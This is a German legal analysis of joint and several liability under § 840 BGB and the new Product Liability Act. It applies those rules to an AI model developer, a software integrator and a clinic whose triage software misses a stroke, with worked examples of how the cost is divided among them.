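# Joint and several liability under § 840 BGB and harms caused along the AI value chain

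## How German law treats several people liable for one harm

Under joint and several liability (Gesamtschuld), each of several debtors owes the whole sum, but the creditor may collect it only once. The German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB) applies this rule when more than one person is responsible for the same tortious harm. The injured person can claim the full amount from any one of those liable, who can then claim the others' shares from them. German lawyers distinguish the external relation, between the injured person and those liable, from the internal relation among those liable, in which the cost is finally divided.

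Joint and several liability matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because one company often trains a model, another builds a product on it and a third uses the product. A patient or customer who is harmed may not know which company made the mistake. Germany's new Product Liability Act, which applies from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and so increases the number of parties who may be liable. Joint and several liability helps an injured person only if at least two of the companies are liable.

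### Liability with and without fault

In German tort law, people bear their own losses unless there is a recognised reason to shift them to someone else, as Saarland University explains in its teaching materials. The most familiar reason is wrongdoing. Under § 823(1) BGB, anyone who intentionally or negligently harms another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or certain comparable rights must compensate for the damage if the harm was unlawful. The provision does not cover purely financial loss, such as a missed contract.

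Negligence means a failure to take the care that the situation demands. Where the harm is indirect, as it usually is with a product or software, fault-based liability depends on whether the defendant breached a duty to protect others from a danger under its control (a Verkehrspflicht). Judges work out these duties case by case. Zech, in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*, considers this difficult for new technology because courts will generally know less about its risks than the companies that develop it. If everyone involved took the care required, nobody is liable for fault and the injured person bears the loss.

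Sometimes the law presumes fault. Under § 831 BGB, a business is liable for harm that its workers unlawfully cause in doing their job, unless it can show, in essence, that it chose and supervised them properly. Liability without fault (Gefährdungshaftung) goes further: it covers permitted but dangerous activities, and careful conduct is not in itself a defence. The keeper of a pet dog is liable in this way under § 833 BGB, as is the keeper of a car under the Road Traffic Act (StVG). Most such rules are in special statutes outside the Civil Code.

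### The three roles in the AI value chain

In a hypothetical clinic, the emergency department uses triage software, which sorts arriving patients by urgency. The company that trained the underlying language model and supplies it over the internet is the model developer. The firm that built the triage software on that model is the integrator. The clinic, which uses the finished system in its own work, is the deployer.

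The model might drop a symptom from a long description, the integrator might have released the program without testing it on such descriptions, and the clinic might have let staff follow the ranking without looking at the patient. These would be three separate failings, with no agreement or common plan linking them.

Zech groups the parties a little differently, with developers and manufacturers on one side and operators and mere users on the other. In Zech's view, merely developing a technology does not normally make anyone liable, although spreading an especially dangerous one might. A model developer in the sense used here also supplies the model to others, which makes it closer to Zech's manufacturer. Zech also gives a reason not to infer liability from a party's title alone. With systems that learn, influence over behaviour moves from whoever programs the system to whoever trains it,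 and an operator that takes over the training gains control that it would not have over ordinary software. A clinic that fine-tunes the triage program on its own records, for example, is no longer just a deployer, because it has taken over part of the training.

### Two careless drivers and a loss of €10,000

Suppose two drivers, Albers and Brandt, collide at a junction. Albers was speeding and Brandt was looking at a phone. One of the cars slides onto the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg, causing a loss of €10,000. Both drivers were negligent and helped cause the injury, so each is liable to the pedestrian under § 823(1). In practice the keepers of the cars and their insurers would be liable too, but this example omits them.

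Here § 840(1) BGB comes in. Where several people are responsible "side by side" (nebeneinander) for the damage arising from a tort, they are liable as joint and several debtors. The provision gives the pedestrian no new claim. As the reinsurer Gen Re points out in a legal newsletter, it presupposes that each person already owes compensation. Holler and Schmaus (2022), in *Die Haftungs- und Zurechnungseinheit*, follow the leading Munich commentary in calling it a hinge, because it connects liabilities that exist already to the general rules on joint debts. It covers people who acted together on purpose, and equally people like Albers and Brandt, whose separate mistakes met by accident. (Other rules deal with cases in which nobody can tell whose act did the damage.)

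Under § 421, the creditor, here the pedestrian, may claim "full or part performance from each of the obligors", in the English version of LawEuro's *Division 7. More than one obligor and obligee* (2021), and all of them remain bound until the creditor has received everything. The pedestrian can therefore sue Albers for the whole €10,000, or Albers for €8,000 and Brandt for €2,000, regardless of how much each is to blame. Holler and Schmaus recall that the old textbook label for a creditor in this comfortable position was "pasha".

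If Albers pays the €10,000, the pedestrian can claim nothing more from Brandt, because under § 422(1) payment by one debtor also counts for the others. If Albers pays only €6,000, both drivers still owe the remaining €4,000. Damages should restore the injured person to where they would have been without the accident, and a second €10,000 would leave the pedestrian better off than that. Meier (2012) notes in *Solidary Obligations* that in Roman law, by contrast, the victim of several thieves could collect the full amount from each of them, since the payment was partly a punishment.

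Most other events affect only the debtor concerned (§ 425). For example, a lawsuit against Albers stops the limitation period for the claim against Albers but not for the one against Brandt. If a pedestrian spends years suing only Albers and then learns that Albers has no money, the claim against Brandt may already be time-barred.

Albers has now paid for an accident that was only half Albers's doing, and can seek recourse from Brandt under § 426. Joint debtors share the debt equally among themselves unless something else determines their shares. For damages, courts consider how much each contributed to the harm and how much each was at fault. If the two were equally careless, Albers can recover €5,000 from Brandt. The pedestrian's claim against Brandt also passes to Albers to the same extent, together with any security attached to it.

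The pedestrian's own carelessness complicates the external relation. If the pedestrian was as careless as each driver, the pedestrian bears one third of the loss and the drivers together owe about €6,667. But if the pedestrian's blame is compared with Albers's alone, the two are equally at fault, and Albers would owe only €5,000. According to Holler and Schmaus, the prevailing approach combines these two calculations. The pedestrian can recover at most €5,000 by suing Albers alone and can then claim the remaining €1,667 from Brandt, or can sue both at once for the full €6,667.

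### Which debts belong to the group

The word "tort" in § 840(1) might suggest proven wrongdoing only. The courts read it more widely. In its judgment VI ZR 25/04 of 14 June 2005, which the accident insurers' federation HVBG (2005) reprinted, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) dealt with a roofer who had fallen about five metres through a window opening hidden under roofing felt. The general contractor's workers had left the opening unsecured. They were at fault themselves, while the contractor was liable only on the presumption of § 831, and the court treated them all as joint debtors under § 840(1). (The contractor did not have to pay straight away. Accident insurance law shielded the workers from liability, and the court sent the case back to establish whether the contractor had broken a safety duty of its own.)

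On the better view, a debtor liable without fault is also a joint debtor and owes the injured person the whole sum. The absence of fault matters only afterwards, when the debtors divide the loss among themselves. Holler and Schmaus describe § 840(2) and (3) as exceptions that take such liability out of the joint debt, but this is hard to reconcile with the wording. The subsections allocate the loss only between the debtors "in their relation to one another", which would have little point if they were not joint debtors. The 2005 judgment likewise treats the contrast between strict liability and proven fault as a matter for the internal relation. A few pages later, Holler and Schmaus also list both subsections among the rules that adjust the shares under § 426.

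A person who is not liable for the harm is not a joint debtor. University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a digest of German decisions, summarises a 2001 Berlin case in which two dogs were involved in an accident and injured a woman. The insurer of one dog's owner paid her and asked her husband, who owned the other dog, for half. Spouses owe each other only the care they take in their own affairs. The husband had met that standard, and the court held that this also excluded his strict liability. He was therefore not a joint debtor, and the insurer's claim failed.

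A debtor who is liable only in contract falls outside § 840(1) but can still be a joint debtor under § 421, which applies regardless of the legal basis of each debt. Each debtor must owe the whole, and the creditor must be entitled to it only once. Stegemann's *Die Gesamtschuld (§§ 421 ff. BGB)* gives the standard example of an architect and a builder who are jointly liable for the same defect under separate contracts, even if one owes damages and the other a repair. One debtor may also owe in contract and another in tort. So if a patient can show that the clinic breached the treatment contract and that the integrator was negligent, each owes the full loss.

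The courts also require the debts to be of equal rank (Gleichstufigkeit), a condition that does not appear in the text of the statute. Lecture slides from the University of Bonn (2015) treat contract and tort liability as equal in rank, but not the liability of an insurer and the wrongdoer, or of a guarantor and the main borrower. In those pairs, one party pays only provisionally, and the other should ultimately bear the loss.

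Recourse can depend on whether two liabilities rank equally, as the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil XI ZR 429/19* (2020) shows. Two cars had collided, and nobody could establish how. One of them belonged to a bank as security for a loan, and the borrower was its keeper. The other driver's insurer had to compensate the bank in full, although as between the two keepers each was liable for half. The insurer then sought half of the money from the borrower. The borrower was not liable to the bank for the accident, but had promised in the loan documents to keep the car in repair. The court held that this promise, which depended neither on fault nor on driving, did not rank equally with the insurer's liability for the accident. The insurer and the borrower were therefore not joint debtors, and the insurer had to bear the whole cost without recourse to the borrower.

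Saarland University's *Gläubiger- und Schuldnermehrheiten*, a teaching text on multiple creditors and debtors, argues that the condition solves a problem that does not exist. Section 426 can already put the entire loss on one debtor and none on the other, whereas the substitute routes outside the joint debt allow only full recourse or none. Meier reports a certain tendency in German scholarship towards the same view. The argument is good, but the court kept to its test in the 2020 judgment. The dispute matters for a company whose only link to the harm is a contractual promise, but hardly matters for companies that are all liable in tort, because § 840(1) imposes the joint debt on them directly.

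### The alternative: each pays only a share

The Civil Code also contains the opposite model. Under § 420, where several people owe something divisible, each owes only an equal part in case of doubt. Money is divisible, so without a special rule Albers and Brandt might each have owed only €5,000. Saarland University observes that this nominal default hardly occurs in practice. It explains that the legislature displaced it for torts because the creditor would otherwise have to pursue every debtor separately and bear the risk that any one of them cannot pay.

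If both drivers are solvent and equally to blame, the two models lead to the same result, apart from the trouble of collecting. The results differ if Brandt is insolvent.

| | Pedestrian receives | Albers finally bears | Brandt finally bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only, both can pay | €10,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Shares only, Brandt insolvent | €5,000 | €5,000 | €0 |
| Joint liability, both can pay | €10,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
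| Joint liability, Brandt insolvent | €10,000 | €10,000 | €0 |

The same figures apply if Brandt drove off and nobody can identify the driver, or if Brandt has moved somewhere a judgment can't be enforced. Under joint liability, Albers bears the missing €5,000. With more than two debtors, those who can still pay share the shortfall.

Meier found that all European legal systems, not only Germany's, make independent wrongdoers who cause the same damage each liable for all of it, rather than in proportion to their contribution. The justification is fairly intuitive, since someone has to bear the risk that one debtor doesn't pay, and Albers did at least help to cause the accident. The rule is less comfortable when contributions are very unequal. A driver with a tenth of the blame also owes the pedestrian the full €10,000, and bears that whole amount if the other driver has no money.

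The protection is also limited to claims against people who are themselves liable. If Albers had driven carefully, only Brandt would be liable, and the pedestrian would bear the loss from Brandt's insolvency. Similarly, a patient harmed by the triage software bears the loss if only one of the three companies is liable and that company cannot pay.

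## When developer, integrator and deployer each owe the whole sum

In March 2027 a patient comes to the clinic's emergency department with a weak left arm and slurred speech. A nurse types a long description into the triage software, which sends it to the developer's hosted language model. The model leaves the slurred speech out of its summary, and the software rates the patient as not urgent. The staff rely on the rating and miss signs they could have seen for themselves. When a doctor recognises the stroke hours later, it is too late to give the drug that dissolves the clot, and the patient's left side stays paralysed.

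The loss is €600,000 for care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. This covers only the harm that prompt treatment would have prevented, since nobody in the chain caused the stroke itself. The example ignores social insurers, which in practice would pay part of the loss and take over that part of the claim. The patient can demand the full €600,000 from any one of the clinic, the integrator and the developer only if that party is itself liable.

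### The clinic's liability for fault

A clinic that uses software it did not make is liable only for fault. Under the treatment contract it owes care of the accepted professional standard (§ 630a BGB), and its staff's mistakes count as its own. In tort, § 823(1) and the presumption in § 831 apply. A program's rating doesn't lower the standard, so a nurse who can hear slurred speech has to act on it whatever the rating. The clinic has a better defence if only the software could have detected the danger. If it chose a suitable product, trained its staff and supervised how they used it, it may not be at fault and would then owe nothing.

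The patient normally has to prove both the treatment error and that it caused the injury. Causation is hard to prove after a stroke, because some patients stay paralysed even with prompt treatment. Under section 630h(5) BGB, the law presumes that a gross error caused the injury if such an error can generally cause an injury of that kind. A gross error is one that a competent professional simply must not make, and overlooking plain signs of a stroke could well qualify.

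### The new Product Liability Act

The integrator and the developer may also be liable for fault, but the patient would have to show what went wrong inside two software companies. The new Product Liability Act removes that burden because liability under it does not depend on fault. Under § 1, the manufacturer of a defective product must compensate people for injury and death, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data.

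The Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Germany*, and passed the act on 8 October. The section numbers and rules given here come from the government bill with its official reasons, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) reports that the legal affairs committee submitted a recommendation before the vote, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check it in the Federal Law Gazette.

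Under the transitional rule in § 23, the old act of 1989 still governs products that came onto the market or into service by 8 December 2026. Lawyers disputed whether software without a physical carrier was a product under that act. In the clinic case, the triage software and the model are both assumed to have come onto the market after that date. If the clinic had bought a program released in summer 2026, the patient would probably have to rely on the old law, unless a later update changed the program so much that it counts as a new product.

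### Defect or mere information?

Software is a product under § 2. The Bundesregierung includes programs accessed through the cloud and names AI systems as an example. The integrator developed the triage program and is therefore its manufacturer (§ 3).

The integrator might object that its program ran as designed and merely delivered wrong information. The official reasons do exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the term "software". The Court of Justice of the European Union likewise held in 2021, under the previous directive, that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction.

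This objection should fail for triage software. The newspaper only carried advice that a person had written, whereas the program produces the rating itself, and clinics buy it for that purpose. The Bundesregierung also gives the example of a navigation service whose failure causes an autonomous car to crash. The car maker and the service provider are both liable, although the service supplies only data. A general chatbot that answers a health question is closer to the newspaper, and the outcome there is open.

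Still, one wrong rating doesn't prove a defect. A product is defective under § 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people may expect, and nobody may expect nurses or software to triage without a single miss. The patient has a stronger case if the program regularly loses symptoms from long descriptions than if it misjudged one unusual patient. A product's failure to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent also counts against it, as when a smoke detector doesn't sound in a fire, and this arguably applies to triage software. Nicolas (2026) expects, in the news report on the act *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, that the courts will have to work out which software errors justify damages.

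### The hosted model as a component

The developer's liability comes from § 4. If a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of both are liable, provided that the product's maker built the component in or agreed to its inclusion. A component can be a physical thing, an intangible item or a connected service, meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform at least one of its functions.

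A hosted language model fits this definition in two ways. It is software that customers reach over the internet, and the triage program can't produce a rating without it. Whether the model is classed as software or as a service makes no difference to the patient's claim. It would matter if the clinic's IT department had swapped in another model without the integrator's agreement. The Bundesregierung explains that only the component's maker is liable in such a case, and only if the component is itself a product. Products include software but not mere services.

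The developer has a defence under § 9(3) if the fault lies in the design of the integrator's product or in instructions the integrator gave the developer. If the integrator had told the model to cut every description to thirty words, the missing symptom would result from the integrator's design, and the developer would not be liable under the act. If the model drops symptoms from long texts without any such instruction, the defence fails. The developer has to prove the facts that support the defence. A clause in its terms of use that forbids medical use cannot take away the patient's claim (§ 18), but it might help the developer argue that nobody could expect its model to be safe for triage. This argument is weak if the developer knew that it was supplying a maker of triage software.

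Model developers often update a hosted model after customers have built on it. Normally a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably arose after the product came onto the market. But this exception does not cover defects from software, updates or connected services while the manufacturer still controls the product. Under § 8, a manufacturer also has control when it agrees to someone else supplying an update. So if the developer's update introduced the flaw, the integrator is liable too, even if it never touched the model.

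### Fine-tuning, own brands and open-source models

A deployer can become a manufacturer, most simply by putting its own name on the software and so presenting itself as the maker (§ 3). Under § 5, anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's agreement, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes the manufacturer of the modified product.

Whether a change is substantial depends first on product safety law, which for triage software probably means the rules on medical devices and the EU's AI Act. If those rules set no test, § 5(2) sets two conditions. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new danger, change the kind of danger or raise the risk. If a clinic fine-tunes a program designed for adults on children's records and then uses it on children,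 the change would probably meet both conditions. Teaching the program the clinic's abbreviations would probably meet neither. If the integrator offers fine-tuning as a feature, the clinic acts with the integrator's agreement, so § 5 does not apply and the integrator remains liable for resulting defects.

A clinic that has become a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the product that its change did not affect (§ 9(4)). This works well for a refurbished machine with new brakes and an old engine. But fine-tuning usually changes parameters that affect the model's behaviour as a whole, so the clinic may find it very difficult to prove that any part was unaffected.

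The open-source exemption can remove the developer as a debtor. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business activity is not a product, and its maker is not liable as a component maker either. If the integrator had built its program on a free model from a university, the integrator alone would be liable under the act for the model's defects. The Bundesregierung considers supply to be a business activity if the provider charges a price, or takes personal data and uses them for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A developer that charges for access to its hosted model therefore can't rely on the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Freely downloadable weights are not enough for a model to qualify, because the source code must be open and users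 must be free to use, change and pass on the software.

### Developers outside the EU

A developer based in the United States is liable under the same rules, but suing it and collecting the money may take years. Section 10 therefore adds two debtors if the maker of a product or component is outside the EU: the importer, who first brought it onto the EU market, and a representative in the EU whom the manufacturer has appointed in writing to carry out certain tasks.

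The importer rule suits shipped goods better than a model that customers reach directly over the internet, because there may be no importer if the developer supplies European customers itself. The representative could be more useful, because the AI Act obliges many non-European developers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and such an appointment appears to satisfy § 10. The patient in the clinic case can also sue the integrator if it is based in the EU.

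If no manufacturer, importer, representative or fulfilment provider in the EU can be found, a supplier is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request (§ 12). The clinic uses the software but does not pass it on, so it is not a supplier.

### Three debtors for €600,000

The clinic, the integrator and the developer are joint debtors for the full €600,000 if the patient establishes that each is liable. For the integrator and the developer, this follows from § 15 of the new act, which implements Article 12(1) of the Product Liability Directive. Article 12(1) requires joint and several liability only among businesses liable under the directive, which the clinic is not. But § 15 applies whenever several people owe compensation for the same harm, and its wording does not require each debt to arise under the act. Even if a court read § 15 more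 narrowly, § 840(1) and § 421 BGB would lead to the same result.

Under § 14(2), which follows Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when somebody else's conduct also contributed to the harm. The Bundesregierung gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security hole in a product. The integrator therefore cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that a competent nurse would have caught the mistake. The Bundesregierung adds that the rule does not apply to recourse among the debtors, where the nurse's failure to catch the mistake does count.

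### Evidence from the companies

The patient cannot see how the model processed the description. Under § 19, a claimant who has sued and can make the claim plausible may ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In the clinic case, this could include logs of the request and the answer, test results and earlier complaints. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from data it holds. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The Bundesregierung assumed in its cost estimate that a disclosure takes a company about 40 minutes, which seems very optimistic for a language model.

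The order covers only evidence that the defendant controls. If the patient sues the integrator alone, they may not be able to obtain the developer's internal tests, which is a practical reason to sue both. A patient who learns only during the lawsuit whose model the software uses may still have time to sue that developer, because the three-year limitation period for each debtor starts only once the patient knows, or should know, who that debtor is (§ 16).

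The court presumes that the product was defective (§ 20) if the defendant disobeys a disclosure order, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if such injuries typically result from such defects. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The Bundesregierung mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as signs of such complexity. The defendant may rebut the presumption in each case.

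### If nobody can tell who caused the harm

An older rule in the Civil Code, § 830(1) sentence 2 BGB, covers uncertain causation. If two people carelessly throw stones, one stone hits a passer-by in the eye, and nobody can tell who threw it, both are liable for the whole injury. Each must have acted in a way that would make them liable if they had caused the harm, and it must be certain that one of them caused it. The rule does not apply if possibly none of them caused the harm, for example if a patient might have been paralysed even with perfect care.

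The courts also refuse to apply § 830 if one person is certainly liable for the whole harm. For example, a driver knocks down a pedestrian, a second car then runs over the pedestrian, and nobody can establish which collision caused the worst injury. The first driver is liable for everything, because the second collision was a consequence of the first. The Federal Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that § 830 does not then make the second driver liable as well. In its view, the rule protects injured people who would otherwise get nothing because they cannot prove who caused the harm, and this pedestrian already has a claim against the first driver. The pedestrian therefore bears the risk that the first driver is insolvent.

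§ 830 may apply less often under the new act. Suppose the triage software consulted two models from different developers, one of them dropped the symptom, and the logs are gone. This looks like the case of the two stone-throwers. But the integrator is liable for its defective product whichever model failed, so on the courts' reasoning the patient can't use § 830 against the developers. The patient would have to show under § 20 that one particular model was probably defective, which is difficult when both are equally suspect. If the integrator is insolvent and the clinic did nothing wrong, the patient may recover nothing from the developers.

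### If the patient was careless too

Suppose the staff had told the patient to report at once if anything got worse. The patient's leg went numb, and the patient sat and waited. Fault on the patient's side reduces the claim under § 254 BGB, including claims under the new act, as Article 13(2) of the directive allows. (A court might well be lenient here, since a stroke can cloud a person's judgement.)

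We leave the integrator aside for now and assume that the patient, the clinic and the developer are each one third to blame. Under the combined calculation used for the pedestrian and the two drivers, each debtor owes at most half of the €600,000 loss, or €300,000, and the patient recovers two thirds, or €400,000, in all. The Federal Court of Justice developed this method in 1959 (BGHZ 30, 203). If the clinic pays its €300,000, the developer owes the remaining €100,000. The two debts overlap by only €200,000, and if one debtor is insolvent, the patient gets €300,000 from the other.

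This cap appears compatible with § 14(2). If the clinic had not been involved, the developer and the patient would have been equally to blame, and the developer would have owed the same €300,000.

Adding the integrator changes the total only if it made its own mistake. If the patient and all three debtors are equally to blame, each debtor still owes at most €300,000, but the patient recovers three quarters of the loss, or €450,000. If the integrator merely passed on the developer's flaw, a court would probably assign the two companies a single share, and the total would remain €400,000.

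### Claims outside the new act

Only natural persons can claim under the new act. If faulty control software overheats a cold store and ruins a wholesaler's medicines, the wholesaler must prove under § 823(1) that each company it sues was at fault. Those at fault are then jointly and severally liable under § 840(1). To recover purely financial loss, a company usually needs a claim in contract.

The general law also governs harm to reputation. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, decided a case (file number 26 O 869/26) about the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, the summary linked the publisher to subscription traps and dubious invoices. According to the publisher, the summary had mixed in information about unrelated companies. Google argued that it only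 displayed other people's information and was responsible only once it knew of an obvious violation.

LG München I attributed the answers to Google and prohibited most of the statements under § 823(1) and the rule on injunctions in § 1004 BGB. The law firm SKW Schwarz takes this to mean that a provider is in principle liable as if it had written such a text itself. According to the website Xpert.Digital, an appeal is planned, so the ruling may not stand.

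The publisher obtained an injunction rather than damages, and Google supplied both the AI and the search engine, so the court did not have to consider joint and several liability. If a smaller search company had shown the same summary using another developer's model, the court's reasoning would apply first to the search company, because it presented the text to the public. The developer would owe damages only if it had breached a duty of its own, and § 840(1) would then make the two companies jointly and severally liable.

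## How those liable divide the cost among themselves

The patient in the clinic case will probably seek compensation from the clinic first, because it is nearby and has insurance. If the clinic pays the full €600,000 and the integrator and the developer are also liable, § 426 BGB gives the clinic two claims against them.

### The clinic's own claim and the patient's old one

Under § 426(1), joint debtors owe each other a contribution. The clinic's own claim to this contribution arises with the joint debt, before anyone has paid. At that stage, the clinic can demand that the integrator and the developer pay their shares to the patient. Once it has paid more than its own share, it can demand payment to itself.

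Under § 426(2), the patient's claims against the other two companies also pass to the clinic, up to the amount of recourse it is owed. The claims pass unchanged, so the developer can raise every defence it had against the patient, for example that the claim is time-barred. Such a defence doesn't affect the clinic's own claim. The clinic can recover the money only once, but it can rely on whichever claim is easier to prove or not yet time-barred.

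The patient has priority. If the clinic has paid only €400,000 and the developer is running out of money, the clinic may not use the transferred claim to compete with the patient for what is left.

Among those liable, the integrator and the developer each owe the clinic only their own share. But if the two have a single share between them because the integrator merely passed on the developer's flaw, each owes the clinic that entire share.

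The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), leaves the division of cost mostly to national law. Article 14 requires only that a business that has compensated the injured person can seek recourse from the other businesses liable under the directive. The clinic is not liable under the directive, so its recourse depends on German law alone.

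### Why the shares are rarely equal

By default, each of the three would bear €200,000. Equal shares don't make sense for companies that contributed very differently to an injury, so courts set the shares of damages by analogy with § 254 BGB, the rule on an injured person's own carelessness.

Courts look first at causation and then at fault. All three companies helped cause the paralysis, so courts compare how likely each company's contribution made it. The order matters because the integrator and the developer may be liable without fault. If fault came first, a nurse's moment of carelessness could put nearly the whole loss on the clinic, even if the software had made that mistake very likely.

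Under section 15 sentence 2 of the new Product Liability Act, shares similarly depend on the circumstances, in particular on who mainly caused the damage. The German government expects the cost to end up with the maker of the product or component that is best able to avoid defects. That expectation goes further than the Act's wording, because the company that caused an error isn't always the one that could have prevented it most easily. If the model drops a symptom from one description in 500, the developer caused the error, but the integrator might have caught it with a simple check of the summary against the original. A court can consider the integrator's ability to catch the error as one of the circumstances.

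Several facts could move the shares in the clinic case:

- **Control over updates.** A developer that changes a hosted model overnight should bear more than one that announces the change and keeps the old version available. If the clinic failed to install a safety update from the integrator, its own share grows.
- **Known failures.** A company that had complaints or test results about lost symptoms and did nothing will bear more than one that had no reason to suspect a problem.
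- **Warnings.** Under the directive's recitals, a warning can't make a defective product safe, so it doesn't defeat the patient's claim. Between the companies it can count for a lot. If the developer told the integrator that the model was unreliable on long medical texts, the integrator's share rises. A general notice that AI makes mistakes should count for little, since the integrator can't do much with it.
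- **Fine-tuning.** If the clinic retrained the program and this made the error more likely, the clinic's share rises.
- **Human review.** The clinic bears more if a nurse could hear the slurred speech and ignored it. It bears less if the integrator sold the software as a way to manage with fewer nurses.

A change of purpose may also affect how the cost is divided. In the opening chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), Clemens Danda notes that Article 25 of the AI Act can move responsibility from the original provider of an AI system to a company that changes the system's purpose. Danda sees a risk that manufacturers will limit their liability by defining a product's purpose narrowly, although product liability also covers foreseeable use. This is a real concern for the patient, who never saw the definition, but a weaker objection in recourse, because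 the integrator could read the developer's terms before building on the model.

### Dividing the €600,000

In this example, a court sets the shares at 30% for the developer, 50% for the integrator and 20% for the clinic. These percentages are invented. No court has yet divided a loss under § 15, and German lawyers have no tables of typical shares for AI chains like the ones they use for traffic accidents.

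The clinic recovers €180,000 from the developer and €300,000 from the integrator, and bears the remaining €120,000. If the integrator is insolvent, the other two cover its €300,000 under § 426(1) in proportion to their shares, 30 to 20, so the developer pays another €180,000 and the clinic another €120,000.

| | Developer bears | Integrator bears | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €200,000 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
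| Assumed shares, all can pay | €180,000 | €300,000 | €120,000 |
| Assumed shares, integrator insolvent | €360,000 | €0 | €240,000 |
| Assumed shares, only the clinic can pay | €0 | €0 | €600,000 |

The integrator's insolvency doubles what each of the other two pays. A clinic that buys from a small software firm therefore has good reason to ask about the firm's liability insurance.

A debtor who settles may still face recourse from the other debtors. Suppose the patient accepts €200,000 from the integrator, promises not to sue it for more and then collects €400,000 from the clinic. The promise does not bind the clinic, which can still claim the unpaid €100,000 of the integrator's share. The integrator is protected from recourse only if the patient also agrees to reduce the claims against the others by the integrator's share.

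### Liability caps, indemnities and waivers

Suppose the developer's terms cap its liability to the integrator, including for recourse claims, at one year's fees, or €40,000. If the integrator pays the patient €600,000, it recovers €120,000 from the clinic but only €40,000 from the developer, and bears €440,000 instead of €300,000. If the clinic pays, it can claim the full €180,000 from the developer because it never agreed to those terms, so the division of the cost depends partly on whom the patient sues.

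The developer may try to close this gap with an indemnity, a promise by the integrator to cover any claim that arises from its use of the model. The integrator would then have to reimburse the developer for the €180,000.

German law limits liability caps and indemnities if they are standard terms, meaning terms that one side has drafted for many contracts and does not negotiate. Under § 307 BGB, which also protects businesses, a standard term is invalid if it puts the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage. A cap is usually invalid if it also covers gross negligence, or if it limits liability for breach of essential duties to less than the typical foreseeable loss. Indemnities that apply regardless of fault are usually invalid too. Courts strike out an invalid clause instead of reducing it to what the law permits, so a developer whose cap goes too far may end up with no cap at all. The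 developer can often avoid these limits by negotiating the clause individually, or by choosing a foreign law in a cross-border contract.

Under Article 12(2) of the directive, a manufacturer that builds software into its product has no recourse against the software's maker if it has waived recourse by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when the software came onto the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in annual turnover or total assets. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large developer can't qualify by supplying its model through a small subsidiary. The European Union justifies the rule by the need for innovation in software, and adds that the maker of the whole product is liable to the injured person anyway.

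The German bill contains no such rule. The federal government considers it unnecessary because companies of any size are free to waive recourse against each other. Wagner (2026) agrees in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, but sees a practical problem. Waivers will realistically appear in standard terms, and courts assess these under § 307 against the ordinary statutory rule, which grants recourse. Wagner therefore advises adding to § 15 that standard terms may contain the waiver the directive permits.

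Without such an addition, a court should still uphold the waiver for a small developer, since striking it out would defeat the purpose of Article 12(2). A large developer cannot rely on that argument. Even a valid waiver binds only the integrator, so the clinic could still claim €180,000 from a small developer, which may be more than the developer can pay.

### If the helper is an AI

Section 840 BGB sets fixed shares for a few situations. Under § 840(2), if an employer is liable only because § 831 presumes its fault, and the worker is liable too, the worker alone bears the loss as between the two of them. Taken literally, this could put the clinic's entire share on the nurse, but labour law largely prevents that. Employees bear nothing for slight negligence and usually only part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and the employer has to cover the rest.

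An AI system can't take the worker's place in this rule. It has no legal personality and no money, so it can't be a debtor, and § 840(2) can't shift the loss to it. Some lawyers have discussed applying § 831 to AI by analogy, so that a clinic would be liable for its software as it is for its staff. This would help the patient, but it would not make the developer the "worker" who bears the loss, and the ordinary weighing of shares would still apply.

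Section 840(3) could have a greater effect. If one person is liable for an animal or building under §§ 833 to 838 and another is liable for the same harm through fault, the person at fault bears the whole loss internally. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025) examines analogies to both § 831 and § 833 for the keepers of self-driving cars. If a court treated the triage software like an animal and the clinic like its keeper, a careless developer might have to refund everything the clinic had paid. But this is unlikely, because German courts have long refused to extend liability without fault by analogy. The clinic's own carelessness would also be a reason to make it bear a share.

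### When the law protects one of those responsible

Suppose an AI-controlled robot arm crushes a warehouse worker's hand. The software failed to detect the hand, and the employer had removed a safety barrier. The loss is €300,000, and a court would put 60% of it on the arm's maker and 40% on the employer. But under § 104 of Book VII of the Social Code (SGB VII), an employer is generally not liable to its workers for accidents at work unless it caused them on purpose. Instead, statutory accident insurance, which employers fund, covers treatment and pays a pension, but not damages for pain and suffering.

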